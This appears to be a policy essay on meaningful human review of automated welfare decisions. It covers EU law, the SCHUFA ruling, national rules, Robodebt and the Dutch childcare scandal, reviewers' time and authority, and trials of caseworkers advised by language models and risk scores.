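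A rule that only a person can refuse a claim should set a deadline for the decision and require a provisional payment if the agency misses it. The agency should also publish waiting times for manually decided cases separately. Automatic approvals need checks too, because a claimant who is paid by mistake may have to repay the money a year later.

### When an earlier score settles the decision

Requiring a person to make refusals achieves little if a score has in practice already determined the outcome. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, addresses this by giving people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.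 Welfare agencies generally rely on the last exception.

A human signature does not by itself take a decision outside Article 22. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) describes guidelines from the European data protection authorities under which a decision still counts as solely automated if staff simply apply automated profiles and have no substantial influence on the outcome. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

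In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended this protection to an earlier stage of the process in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The case concerned a woman whose loan application failed after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

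The Court disagreed, holding that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA produced that probability automatically, and the German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Creating the score was therefore an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, since the credit agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score was calculated. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

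The same reasoning applies to a fraud unit that sends risk scores to a benefits office. If officers suspend almost everyone with a high score, the unit's scoring may be the decision, even though an officer signs each suspension. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) expects the ruling to apply whenever one body, public or private, uses another's score. It also notes that the same score can be a decision for one user and only one factor for another. The body producing the score may not know in advance which it will be. A Dutch government letter published by Staten-Generaal, the country's parliament, interprets the judgment the same way: Article 22 applies when the outcome depends mainly on the score, even if a person takes the final decision.

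The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement is grounds for suspicion, but officials might agree with a score because it is usually right. The question is whether they would have decided differently when the evidence called for it.

Austria's public employment service developed a system that used personal data to estimate jobseekers' prospects, and the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. According to Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the authority conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the service and that nobody could review compliance with them. The court sent the case back for a fresh decision in light of SCHUFA.

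*Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), from the EU agency Eurofound, reports that on 1 September 2025 the lower court found the tool lawful because advisers kept full authority and could override it with additional information. It says the ruling supported the tool's continued use, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had had to delete all the data and that the project was over. The authority's objection is still sound for anyone drafting a rule. An agency can withdraw an internal guideline without telling claimants, so the reviewer's power to disagree belongs in the law or in a binding instruction.

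The SCHUFA test is now settled law in Austria, where Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) restated it. Regulators have also begun to enforce it. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian order of September 2025 that barred a credit agency from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent. Disputes over small sums can reach the CJEU. Its February 2025 judgment on explaining automated decisions arose from a dispute over a phone contract at €10 a month (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025).

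An agency may still use scores to organise its work. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a person has to intervene between the automated choice and its consequences. Software may select a claim for an official to examine, but if the selection alone triggers a home visit, or the agency automatically passes the flag to other authorities, the consequences have begun before anyone has considered the case. Being selected again every year can also become a significant effect, even if each check is minor. Frota similarly holds that predictions may inform a decision about benefit entitlement but must not constitute it.

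### How Germany, Finland and Sweden draw the line

National legislatures decide which automated decisions to authorise under Article 22, and their tests differ. Section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, Germany's general administrative procedure act, allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to let someone repay in instalments. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether the facts meet an open-ended standard.

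Full automation of German social benefit decisions is governed by section 31a of the *SGB X*, the tenth book of the Social Code, which is worded more loosely than the general rule. An agency may automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case, and it must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would not pick up. If a claimant sends a note explaining an unusual payment, an official could therefore have to deal with the case, even if the benefit formula leaves no discretion. This wording suits welfare better because it covers unusual facts as well as open-ended law. It also lets the agency decide what counts as a reason to involve an official.

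Finland's parliament approved its law on automated decision-making in February 2023, and it took effect that May with an 18-month transition for existing systems, according to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma. The text on Finlex (2003), the state's legal database, permits automation if a matter requires no case-specific consideration or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. For example, an official could assess whether someone is fit for work, and software could then calculate the benefit and issue the decision.

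Finnish law also requires that people can ask for a correction free of charge after an automated decision, and software may not decide that request. The authority need not offer this if it has simply granted a claim that affects nobody else, so Finland combines the discretion test with the adverse-effect test. Kela goes further and does not use machine learning or statistical models for automated decisions. Social assistance is not fully automated because it is discretionary. Minna van Gerven, a professor of social policy cited in Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive, still warns that automated decisions can reduce human judgement.

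Sweden's general provision is the most permissive. It lets authorities make decisions automatically and relies on the safeguards that apply to all administrative decisions. *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* argues that such a provision is not enough without other legislation that makes clear what data the agency processes and how the law protects claimants. The article also notes that, under EU case law, a shortage of resources cannot justify interfering with fundamental rights.

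A discretion test gives officials and courts a familiar standard to apply. But a government can remove the need for a person by replacing a flexible rule with a rigid one, which software is then allowed to apply. The test also offers little protection when an agency feeds the wrong facts into a fixed formula, as happened in Australia.

### Robodebt

Robodebt's averaging, which divided a year's income by 26, could turn correct reports into large debts. The worker in the earlier example, who earned nothing while on benefit, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights on benefit. The worker actually owed nothing, because the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

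Staff had long treated differences between tax and benefit records as a starting point for investigation, and could ask employers for payroll records. The department handled about 20,000 such cases a year before it automated the process. By late 2016 it was starting about 20,000 a week, because staff no longer had to establish what a person had earned in each fortnight. Recipients had to find old payslips instead, sometimes from employers they had left years earlier. If they could not, the department kept its estimate based on average earnings.

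According to *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, the scheme issued around 433,000 faulty notices before the government scrapped it in 2020, and a class action ended in a A$1.2 billion settlement. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and A$112 million was compensation. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, of which the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

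A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the problem. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

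The commission recommended a legal framework under which agencies would tell people in plain language that they use automation, offer a clear route to review, and give independent experts access to the rules in the software. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decision systems. The government accepted these recommendations, in full or in principle, in November 2023, but a year later it was still consulting the public on what the framework should contain.

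Together, the four tests would have caught Robodebt, though the discretion test alone could have missed it because dividing annual income by 26 requires no judgement. The notices were adverse, and the harm was hard to undo for people without savings. The data test would have been decisive, since an annual total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Having an official merely confirm the division would not have helped. The official needed to establish the earnings for each fortnight before the department claimed that a debt existed.

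A duty of human review limited to AI would have missed Robodebt, and EU law has a similar gap. *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* concludes that software which applies fixed rules to award or refuse benefits is subject to Article 22 of the GDPR but probably falls outside the EU's AI Act, even though the act classes AI that assesses benefit eligibility as high-risk. The act does cover machine learning that only advises officials, but Article 22 usually does not. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a brief from a research project in eight European countries, asks for a public register that includes simple systems and those that caseworkers operate. A duty of human review should be as broad, and should depend on how a decision affects the claimant.

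### Sorting six decisions

| Decision | Against the claimant? | Hard to undo? | Fixed rule? | Reliable facts? | Before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age pension award | Not if paid in full | Rarely | Yes | Usually | Software may decide |
| Annual uprating | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes | A person checks the formula and a trial run |
| Disability refusal | Yes | Often | No | Often disputed | A person decides |
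| Suspension after a fraud flag | Yes | Often | No | No | A person investigates while payment continues |
| Debt notice | Yes | Often | Usually | Depends on the source | A person confirms the debt |
| Chatbot advice not to apply | In effect | Often | Varies | No | The chatbot should not give it |

The age pension is suitable for automation when the register confirms the claimant's age and the contribution record is complete. If years are missing, a person should check the record before the award goes out, because the pensioner may not notice an underpayment, which could last for decades.

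An annual uprating may raise a million payments by the same percentage. Reviewing each payment would add nothing, but one wrong figure in the formula would affect every recipient, so a person should check the formula before the new rates take effect.

A disability refusal depends on medical evidence and a judgement about what the claimant can do. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions that use health data, which require either the claimant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains suitable safeguards. Software may collect the documents, but a score that officers nearly always follow could itself count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

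A fraud flag is a reason to investigate. When fraud is rare, most flags can be false, and in the earlier calculation about 85% of flagged claims were honest. Payment should continue until an official has found evidence about that particular claimant. An official should also decide on any other consequence of the flag, including a home visit or an entry in another agency's records.

For a debt notice, the source of the earnings figures matters most. If the claimant has confirmed the earnings for each period, an official can check the debt quickly. If the agency has estimated them, the official has to obtain the real figures, or the agency should ask the claimant about the earnings instead of demanding repayment.

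Chatbot advice is the hardest of the six to fit into a legal definition because the agency has made no formal decision. It can still do lasting harm. Someone who is wrongly told that they do not qualify, and believes it, will not apply. That leaves no refusal to review and no file for an auditor to find, and some benefits cannot be backdated. Having an official check every conversation would defeat the purpose of a chatbot, but the agency can stop it from telling anyone that they do not qualify and have it offer the application form and contact with a member of staff instead. Kela says its customers can always get help from a human employee, but someone who has just read that there is no point in applying may not ask for it.

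## What a reviewer needs to make a real decision

An agency that requires a human reviewer to confirm a suspension or a debt must make sure the reviewer is able to refuse. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international group of privacy regulators, lists six considerations for this in its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025): freedom to act, a clear role, expertise, resources, timing, and an employer that judges reviewers by how diligently they work. The resolution is not binding, and the US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The assembly uses "human review" only for a check after the decision, when the person affected can put their case, and calls everything earlier "oversight".

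In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU institutions, examines the assumptions that lead agencies to expect too much of a human check. It concludes that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. In May 2026, the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment that does not test legal compliance. The checklist is meant for EU institutions, but a national benefits agency could use most of it.

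The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a draft guide, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final version that July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes the final guide as a set of requirements, but the authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents it as practical help.

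Ignoring the guide still carries a legal risk. A few weeks later, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied the guide to the Dutch tax administration in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025). It warned that a decision may still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if time pressure or an unclear system hampers an employee.

Timing matters for every other condition. The Global Privacy Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can get help only after the decision has affected them.

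### The file and the reasons for a flag

According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a review may not be meaningful enough if the employee lacks any of the relevant data, including anything the claimant could add. The Global Privacy Assembly also wants reviewers to know the logic of the decision and how the developers trained the system. In a benefits office, the reviewer's screen should show the claim, the claimant's letters, the outside record that conflicts with them and the date of that record. A risk score of 0.83 gives the reviewer nothing to check, so the screen should also state the conflict in a sentence, such as "the tax office lists wages from a second employer in March", so that the reviewer knows whom to call.

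The Council of Europe's handbook notes that officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had no such explanation. From 2013, amid political pressure to stop benefit fraud, the tax authority scored applications with a model trained on past cases, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. For part of that time, the model's inputs included whether the applicant was Dutch.

An official in that position can only search the file for something wrong. This was dangerous because the tax authority's all-or-nothing rule let it reclaim the entire benefit for the year if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. A parent who had received €9,000 and was €300 short on their share could have to repay the full €9,000. A missing signature could have the same effect. The authority also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence,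 and refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

The model was only one of the ways parents came to be treated like this. A fraud team also investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them, often without evidence against the individual family. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised one such operation, which affected more than 200 families. The highest administrative court still upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data.

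Explaining the scores would have helped some of the falsely accused families. An official who saw that nationality had raised a score and found no other grounds for suspicion could have dismissed the flag. But an explanation would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule or protected parents whom the fraud team had cut off as a group. Officials also needed the power to reclaim only the amount in dispute.

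Some Dutch agencies deliberately withhold information from reviewers. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) held group interviews with eleven public bodies for *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*. Staff at some of these bodies know the decision tree that selected a case, while others keep it from the staff who judge whether a claim is lawful, so that those staff start without prejudice. At one agency that uses an algorithm to offer clients extra help, advisers see neither the score nor whether the client was selected at random.

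Hiding the score can work if the reviewer assesses the whole claim afresh, but not if the reviewer has to decide whether the flag was right. The Dutch childcare officials knew they were looking at high-scoring files but had no way to test the suspicion. The Global Privacy Assembly asks organisations to tell reviewers whether their job is to assess the system's decision, accept or change its recommendation, or weigh its output alongside other evidence. The draft Dutch guide suggests that reviewers decide some cases before they see the system's output, and that the agency compare their decisions with it.

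An agency also has to know the reasons before it can give them to a reviewer. The Dutch tax administration uses more than 100 tools to select cases, the oldest from the mid-1990s. For over half of them, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the selection criteria were based on general experience or that nobody had documented where they came from. If a reviewer asked why one of these tools had picked a case, the agency might only be able to say that someone once thought the criterion was sensible.

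A reviewer needs access to the case file, but not to everything the state holds about a person. Someone checking childcare costs does not need to see a parent's second nationality, and the EDPS recommends masking sensitive data that the review does not require. An auditor can quickly check whether reviewers have the system's reasons by opening a recent case and asking the reviewer why the system selected it. A reviewer who can only point to a number or a red warning does not have those reasons.

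### Room to check the facts

If a file is wrong, a reviewer who can only read that file will repeat the error. This happened with Serbia's Social Card registry, which combines data on claimants from several state records and alerts local social workers when those data conflict with a claimant's file. In principle, a social worker reviews each conflict before anyone loses support.

Social workers had less opportunity for the home visits and conversations that would have cleared up the cases involving scrapped cars and funeral donations. Those who relied on the registry could only compare one record with another. Some people who lost assistance may have had undeclared income, but the registry alone was not enough to distinguish them from people with an outdated car registration.

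The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a similar loss in its draft guide. A civil servant with a background in social work might once have assessed a family's finances by talking to them at home, but now both sides depend on an online form. The draft also gives examples of errors a person would notice quickly. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the claimant has a protected address.

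The EDPS wants systems to detect such difficulties themselves. In its welfare example, eligibility software should pass a case to a person if income records contradict the claimant's declaration, or if the claimant reports hardship without documents. This only helps if the person can do more than the software. The reviewer needs permission to accept evidence from outside the registers, such as a scrapyard receipt for a car, and a way to correct or disregard the record. The system must also receive the correction, or it will flag the same car again next month.

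Checking can also burden claimants. According to the draft guide, a request for more information can itself affect someone significantly, so training should cover when to ask and what alternatives exist. A benefits office should first check the documents it already holds, then ask the claimant only for what is missing, and keep paying benefits in the meantime.

An auditor can check whether reviewers have room to gather their own evidence by reading the files from one month's reviews. If none records a call, a visit or a document obtained after the flag, the reviewers have probably been relying only on data the system already had.

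### Power to disagree without penalty

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used software to sort jobseekers into categories. Its advisers had formal authority to change the results but often could not do so in practice. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of the European Data Protection Supervisor's report, lists heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and organisational pressure among the reasons.

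The draft Dutch guide describes how that pressure worked. A handbook told Polish staff that the system recorded any change they made. One adviser from the pilot recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". They would then have to explain themselves. No rule prevented advisers from disagreeing, but they didn't have to explain anything if they agreed.

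Benefit reviewers face similar incentives. If a reviewer dismisses a fraud flag and the claimant later turns out to have lied, the mistake can be traced to the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly confirms the flag, the error may go unnoticed unless the claimant appeals, and even then the reviewer can blame the software. The EDPS notes that staff may avoid overriding a system for fear that its recommendation will later prove correct.

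The Global Privacy Assembly asks organisations to evaluate reviewers on how diligently they did the task, whatever the outcome of the case. Suppose a reviewer calls an employer, checks a payslip and clears the claimant, and the payslip later proves to be a convincing forgery. That reviewer did the job properly, while a colleague who confirmed a suspension without opening the file did not, even if the claimant was committing fraud. The organisation stays accountable for both decisions.

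The reviewer's power to disagree should have a basis in law or a binding instruction. It should also be in the reviewer's written task description, as the EDPS recommends, and a control on the screen should make it easy to use. The draft Dutch guide shows why this matters with the example of a manager who can see that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never received instructions for changing it in the system.

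The EDPS would go further and let reviewers who suspect a systemic fault pause the entire system without risk of reprisal. In a scheme like Robodebt, an official who noticed the same averaging error in ten debt notices could have stopped further notices, whereas correcting single cases would have left the scheme running. Few agencies will want a junior official to halt a national payment system, so a workable version might let any reviewer stop new adverse decisions of one type until a senior official has looked at the problem.

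The clearest sign that reviewers lack real power to dismiss a flag is a procedure that makes dismissing it harder than confirming it. In some offices, a reviewer can confirm a flag alone but needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. Targets for savings or recovered debts have a similar effect. The draft guide's example is an insurance intermediary that instructs its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

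### Competence, and who the reviewers should be

A reviewer has to know benefits law well enough to make the decision without the tool. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that the reviewer should understand in outline how the tool reaches its result and how their own judgement shapes the decision. The draft guide suggests testing whether staff know which inputs matter most, how often the tool is wrong and which groups it flags more often.

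A reviewer also needs basic statistics. A reviewer who hears that a fraud model correctly clears 95% of honest claims may assume that a flagged claim is 95% likely to be fraudulent. In the earlier calculation, about 85% of the flagged claims were honest. A reviewer who knows this will first look for an innocent explanation.

Few people are expert in both disability assessment and machine learning. For such cases, the draft guide proposes that the officials who decide on the claim work in a team with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. A benefits agency would need a data specialist whom reviewers can call to find out whether an odd result comes from the claimant's circumstances or from the model, but the specialist would not need to work on every case.

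*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) recommends that US public benefits agencies have dedicated review staff with the time and support to analyse and overturn decisions. It argues that review should be part of someone's job, not an addition to a full caseload. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote the report for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, two organisations that campaign on the issue, after a workshop with officials, advocates, experts and benefit recipients.

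Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want current recipients to have a real say in whether an agency adopts a system, how it works and how people oversee it. Recipients can do this without access to other people's claims. They can tell designers things the designers don't know, for example that when an employer pays early before a holiday, a worker can appear to have earned two months' wages in one. This is most useful before launch, when the agency can still change what the software counts as a conflict.

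According to the paper, it is not yet clear what training reviewers need, and existing research does not establish which forms of oversight suit benefits. Dutch practice offers little guidance either. Most of the public bodies that Drouen and colleagues studied rely on online courses, and one complained that government-wide courses were too theoretical for front-line staff. One organisation now recruits more highly educated reviewers, hoping they will exercise more critical judgement. These findings are only indicative, because 36 of the 86 organisations surveyed returned complete answers.

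The EDPS suggests training staff on scenarios built from known failures. A Serbian course could use the case of the scrapped car, and a Dutch course could use the case of the missing signature. Agencies should also reconsider their oversight procedures whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete.

The checklist recommends that reviewers do nothing else while reviewing, and that agencies rotate them between tasks to prevent habituation. An agency can follow both recommendations by scheduling review shifts and ordinary casework on different days. The casework also keeps reviewers in practice at deciding claims without the software. Reviewers who can no longer decide claims without it, or who cannot name a type of case it tends to get wrong, lack the competence to check its decisions.

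### Time

Suppose a system flags 10,000 claims a year and a proper review takes 90 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 15,000 hours. If a full-time reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for cases after leave, training and meetings, the agency needs ten reviewers. If it employs three, they have 4,500 hours in total, or 27 minutes per case.

A 90-minute review might consist of 15 minutes to read the file, 10 to understand the flag, 40 to contact the claimant or an employer and study what they send, and 25 to decide and write down the reasons. A reviewer with 27 minutes would have two left after the first two steps. They would probably drop the call to the claimant first, although that call often clears an honest person.

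With three reviewers, the agency can properly review 3,000 flags a year. It could hire seven more people, or set the system to flag only the 3,000 claims with the strongest evidence. It could also let the other 7,000 wait if payment continues. The Global Privacy Assembly accepts that organisations may have to check samples when there are too many decisions to monitor individually. Sampling is a poor solution for suspensions, because most claimants would lose their income without anyone looking at their case.

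The agency could add a second review with few extra staff. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as the withdrawal of funds. Two full reviews of every flag would take 30,000 hours and 20 reviewers, but the agency could limit the second review to flags that the first reviewer wants to uphold. If 85% of flags are false and the first reviewer dismisses them all, 1,500 remain. Reviewing those again takes 2,250 hours, or one and a half extra posts.

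No regulator has set a minimum review time, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says in its draft that no ideal figure exists, because the time needed depends on the decision. It suggests testing the process with reviewers before launch to see how long they need. This is better than dividing existing staff time by the expected number of flags, which shows only how much time is currently available for each one. The EDPS adds a maximum workload per shift and compulsory breaks for people who handle high-stakes or distressing decisions. Many offices instead set a minimum number of cases per day.

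The staffing calculation belongs in the business case for the software. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that agencies often buy these systems to process large numbers of claims more efficiently, but that oversight still needs people and money. If paying for ten reviewers would eliminate the expected savings, those savings probably depended on the reviews not being done properly.

Lack of time is also the easiest failure to detect from outside. An auditor, journalist or member of parliament can work out the time per case from just the number of cases, the number of reviewers and their working hours. If that comes to four minutes for a decision about someone's rent, the quality of the reviewers' training hardly matters.

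### A record of reasons

A written reason lets the claimant see what to contest and helps the agency notice when a system keeps making the same mistake. The Global Privacy Assembly wants reviewers to document their decisions, "particularly" when they reject the system's output. That emphasis makes sense for finding faults in the software, but it could discourage disagreement. A tired reviewer with 27 minutes will tend to confirm a flag if they can do so with one click but must write a paragraph to dismiss it. The Polish advisers knew that any change would be recorded and might need explaining.

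Reviewers should have to write the same short record whether they uphold or dismiss a flag. Similarly, under the draft Dutch guide, reviewers should be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. A useful entry might read: "Flag for second employer. Called employer on 3 May. Job ended before the claim began. Flag dismissed." A record upholding the flag should be just as specific about what the reviewer checked and what the claimant said.

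These records also let an agency measure how well its reviewers work, as long as staff know how it will use them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make people reluctant to question an algorithm. An agency that counts overrides should therefore tell reviewers that a high number may mean the software is performing poorly and will not be held against them.

Poor records are easy to recognise. The same sentence appears in hundreds of files, or the stated reason only repeats the score ("high risk, suspension confirmed"). Sometimes the log shows that the reviewer confirmed the decision a few seconds after opening the case.

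In 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, told the country's tax administration that it still had to establish whether human involvement in its case selection was meaningful. The tax administration had reported that, for more than three-quarters of its selection tools, people were involved after the tool picked a case. Fewer than 10% of the tools had been through a data protection impact assessment, where an agency would normally describe what its reviewers do.

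Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie* (2025), a memo to the responsible minister, summarises the authority's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax administration had not yet been able to show that it did. The authority asked for a plan by 1 December 2025 to test every tool, including those whose reviewers may have worked carefully without recording it.

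## How human reviewers behave when a system advises them

Giving reviewers time, evidence and authority does not guarantee that they will catch the system's mistakes. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from software on questions they would have got right alone. They rarely follow it blindly, though, and they also turn down good advice.

More of this evidence comes from studies of recruiters, bankers, radiologists and child protection workers than from studies of the officials who decide benefit claims. Two experiments published in March 2026 come closest to a benefits office, and both tested advice written by language models.

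### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles on the rules for food stamps. They work for nonprofit organisations and help people apply, but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 answered without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers fixed in advance how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

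The caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the answers right on average. Even a poor chatbot, which was right 53–73% of the time, raised the average to 57%, and a nearly perfect one raised it to 76%.

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group scored 38%. Correct suggestions raised the score to 73%, and wrong ones lowered it to about 19%. The drop was largest on the questions that caseworkers found easiest.

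| Questions | Correct without advice | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column follows from the others. If a chatbot is right on 81 of 100 easy questions, caseworkers will answer about 69 of those 81 correctly, plus about 6 of the remaining 19. The total is 75, the same as they would get right alone. On hard questions, almost any chatbot improves their accuracy because they know so little to begin with. The 81% threshold for easy questions is a rough estimate, since it rests on four questions.

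The researchers also tested a real chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers in Los Angeles. It got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% of a sample that the researchers had rewritten as open questions, which is closer to how clients ask them. A chatbot that was right only 76% of the time on easy questions would make caseworkers less accurate on them, although the questions that caseworkers find easy may be easy for the chatbot too.

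The caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and its quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it. This lack of discrimination also lowered their scores when the advice was good. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, though copying every suggestion would have got all of them right.

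Conditions in a real office could be better or worse. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, whereas caseworkers in an office can check the policy manual. But caseworkers with a chatbot spent 37 seconds on each question, compared with 38 for those without one, so they apparently did little extra checking. Some caseworkers may also stop using such a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation that includes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, notes that use tended to decline.

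### Adjudicators who edited a draft

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Colorado with officials who decide unemployment insurance claims. Whether someone who quit a job qualifies depends on the reason, so these adjudicators often have to send further questions to the claimant or the employer. Eight adjudicators drafted such questions for old claims. In some weeks they worked alone, and in others a language model suggested topics and wrote a first draft. The trial produced 788 drafts. Members of the state's quality assurance team then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

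The adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged in 22% of cases and ignored it almost completely in only 1%. In the rest, they edited the draft, and the quality team strongly preferred the edited versions to the model's own, which is the result a human-in-the-loop rule is meant to produce.

However, the model did not make the adjudicators better or faster. It saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and the quality team saw no clear difference between drafts written with and without it. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, so an agency deciding whether to buy it would have overestimated its benefits if it had relied on a staff survey.

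These results probably show reviewers at their best. The department chose the participants, who had no backlog to clear and knew that colleagues would assess their work. Even when they worked without the model, the quality team preferred their drafts to the ones the department had originally sent to the same claimants in 56% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, the conditions unusually good, or people more careful because they were in a trial. An agency that tests its reviewers before launch will probably also see better results than it would in normal work.

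Editing a draft also differs from confirming a fraud flag because the reviewer can revise a draft but must answer yes or no to a flag. A poor question in a draft usually wastes some of the claimant's time, while wrongly confirming a flag can deprive them of their income.

### Child protection workers with a risk score

Some of the best evidence that people can use a score well comes from child protection, where workers, like those who award benefits, make quick decisions about families from incomplete records. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers in the county decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For families chosen at random, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that the child would enter foster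 care within two years.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of harm, built from six kinds of hospital record, also fell, though this result was only narrowly statistically significant. The teams investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, but they chose different families and did not simply pick the children with the highest scores.

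The score could help without dictating the decision because the teams also considered the new allegation, which the model did not include. Its inputs came mainly from the family's past contact with the agency. A child with no history might have a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires to be investigated. A child with a long history might have a high score even if the latest call described nothing that the law counts as abuse. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some searching through old records, so they could concentrate on what had changed in the family.

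Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) found a similar division of labour with language tools for child welfare. The tools could signal progress or deviations in a case, but they missed developments that called for a trained social worker's judgement, which were the ones staff most wanted help with.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. They could not test this directly because the law did not allow an algorithm to make the decisions by itself.

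From August 2016, workers on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score for most calls. The highest-risk cases also carried a "mandatory screen-in" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Faulty database queries made some of the scores wrong, which let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) study how workers respond to wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

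The workers investigated 66% of the cases with the mandatory label. They clearly did not always follow the software, even though the county had made rejecting the label harder than accepting it. But they still investigated 57% of the cases labelled by mistake. Some of those investigations may have been right anyway, because the call itself gave grounds for concern.

The workers were better at spotting when the tool's score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Over half of the investigations into underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations. When the score was too high, the workers treated the case much like any other case showing that score, except in the top band.

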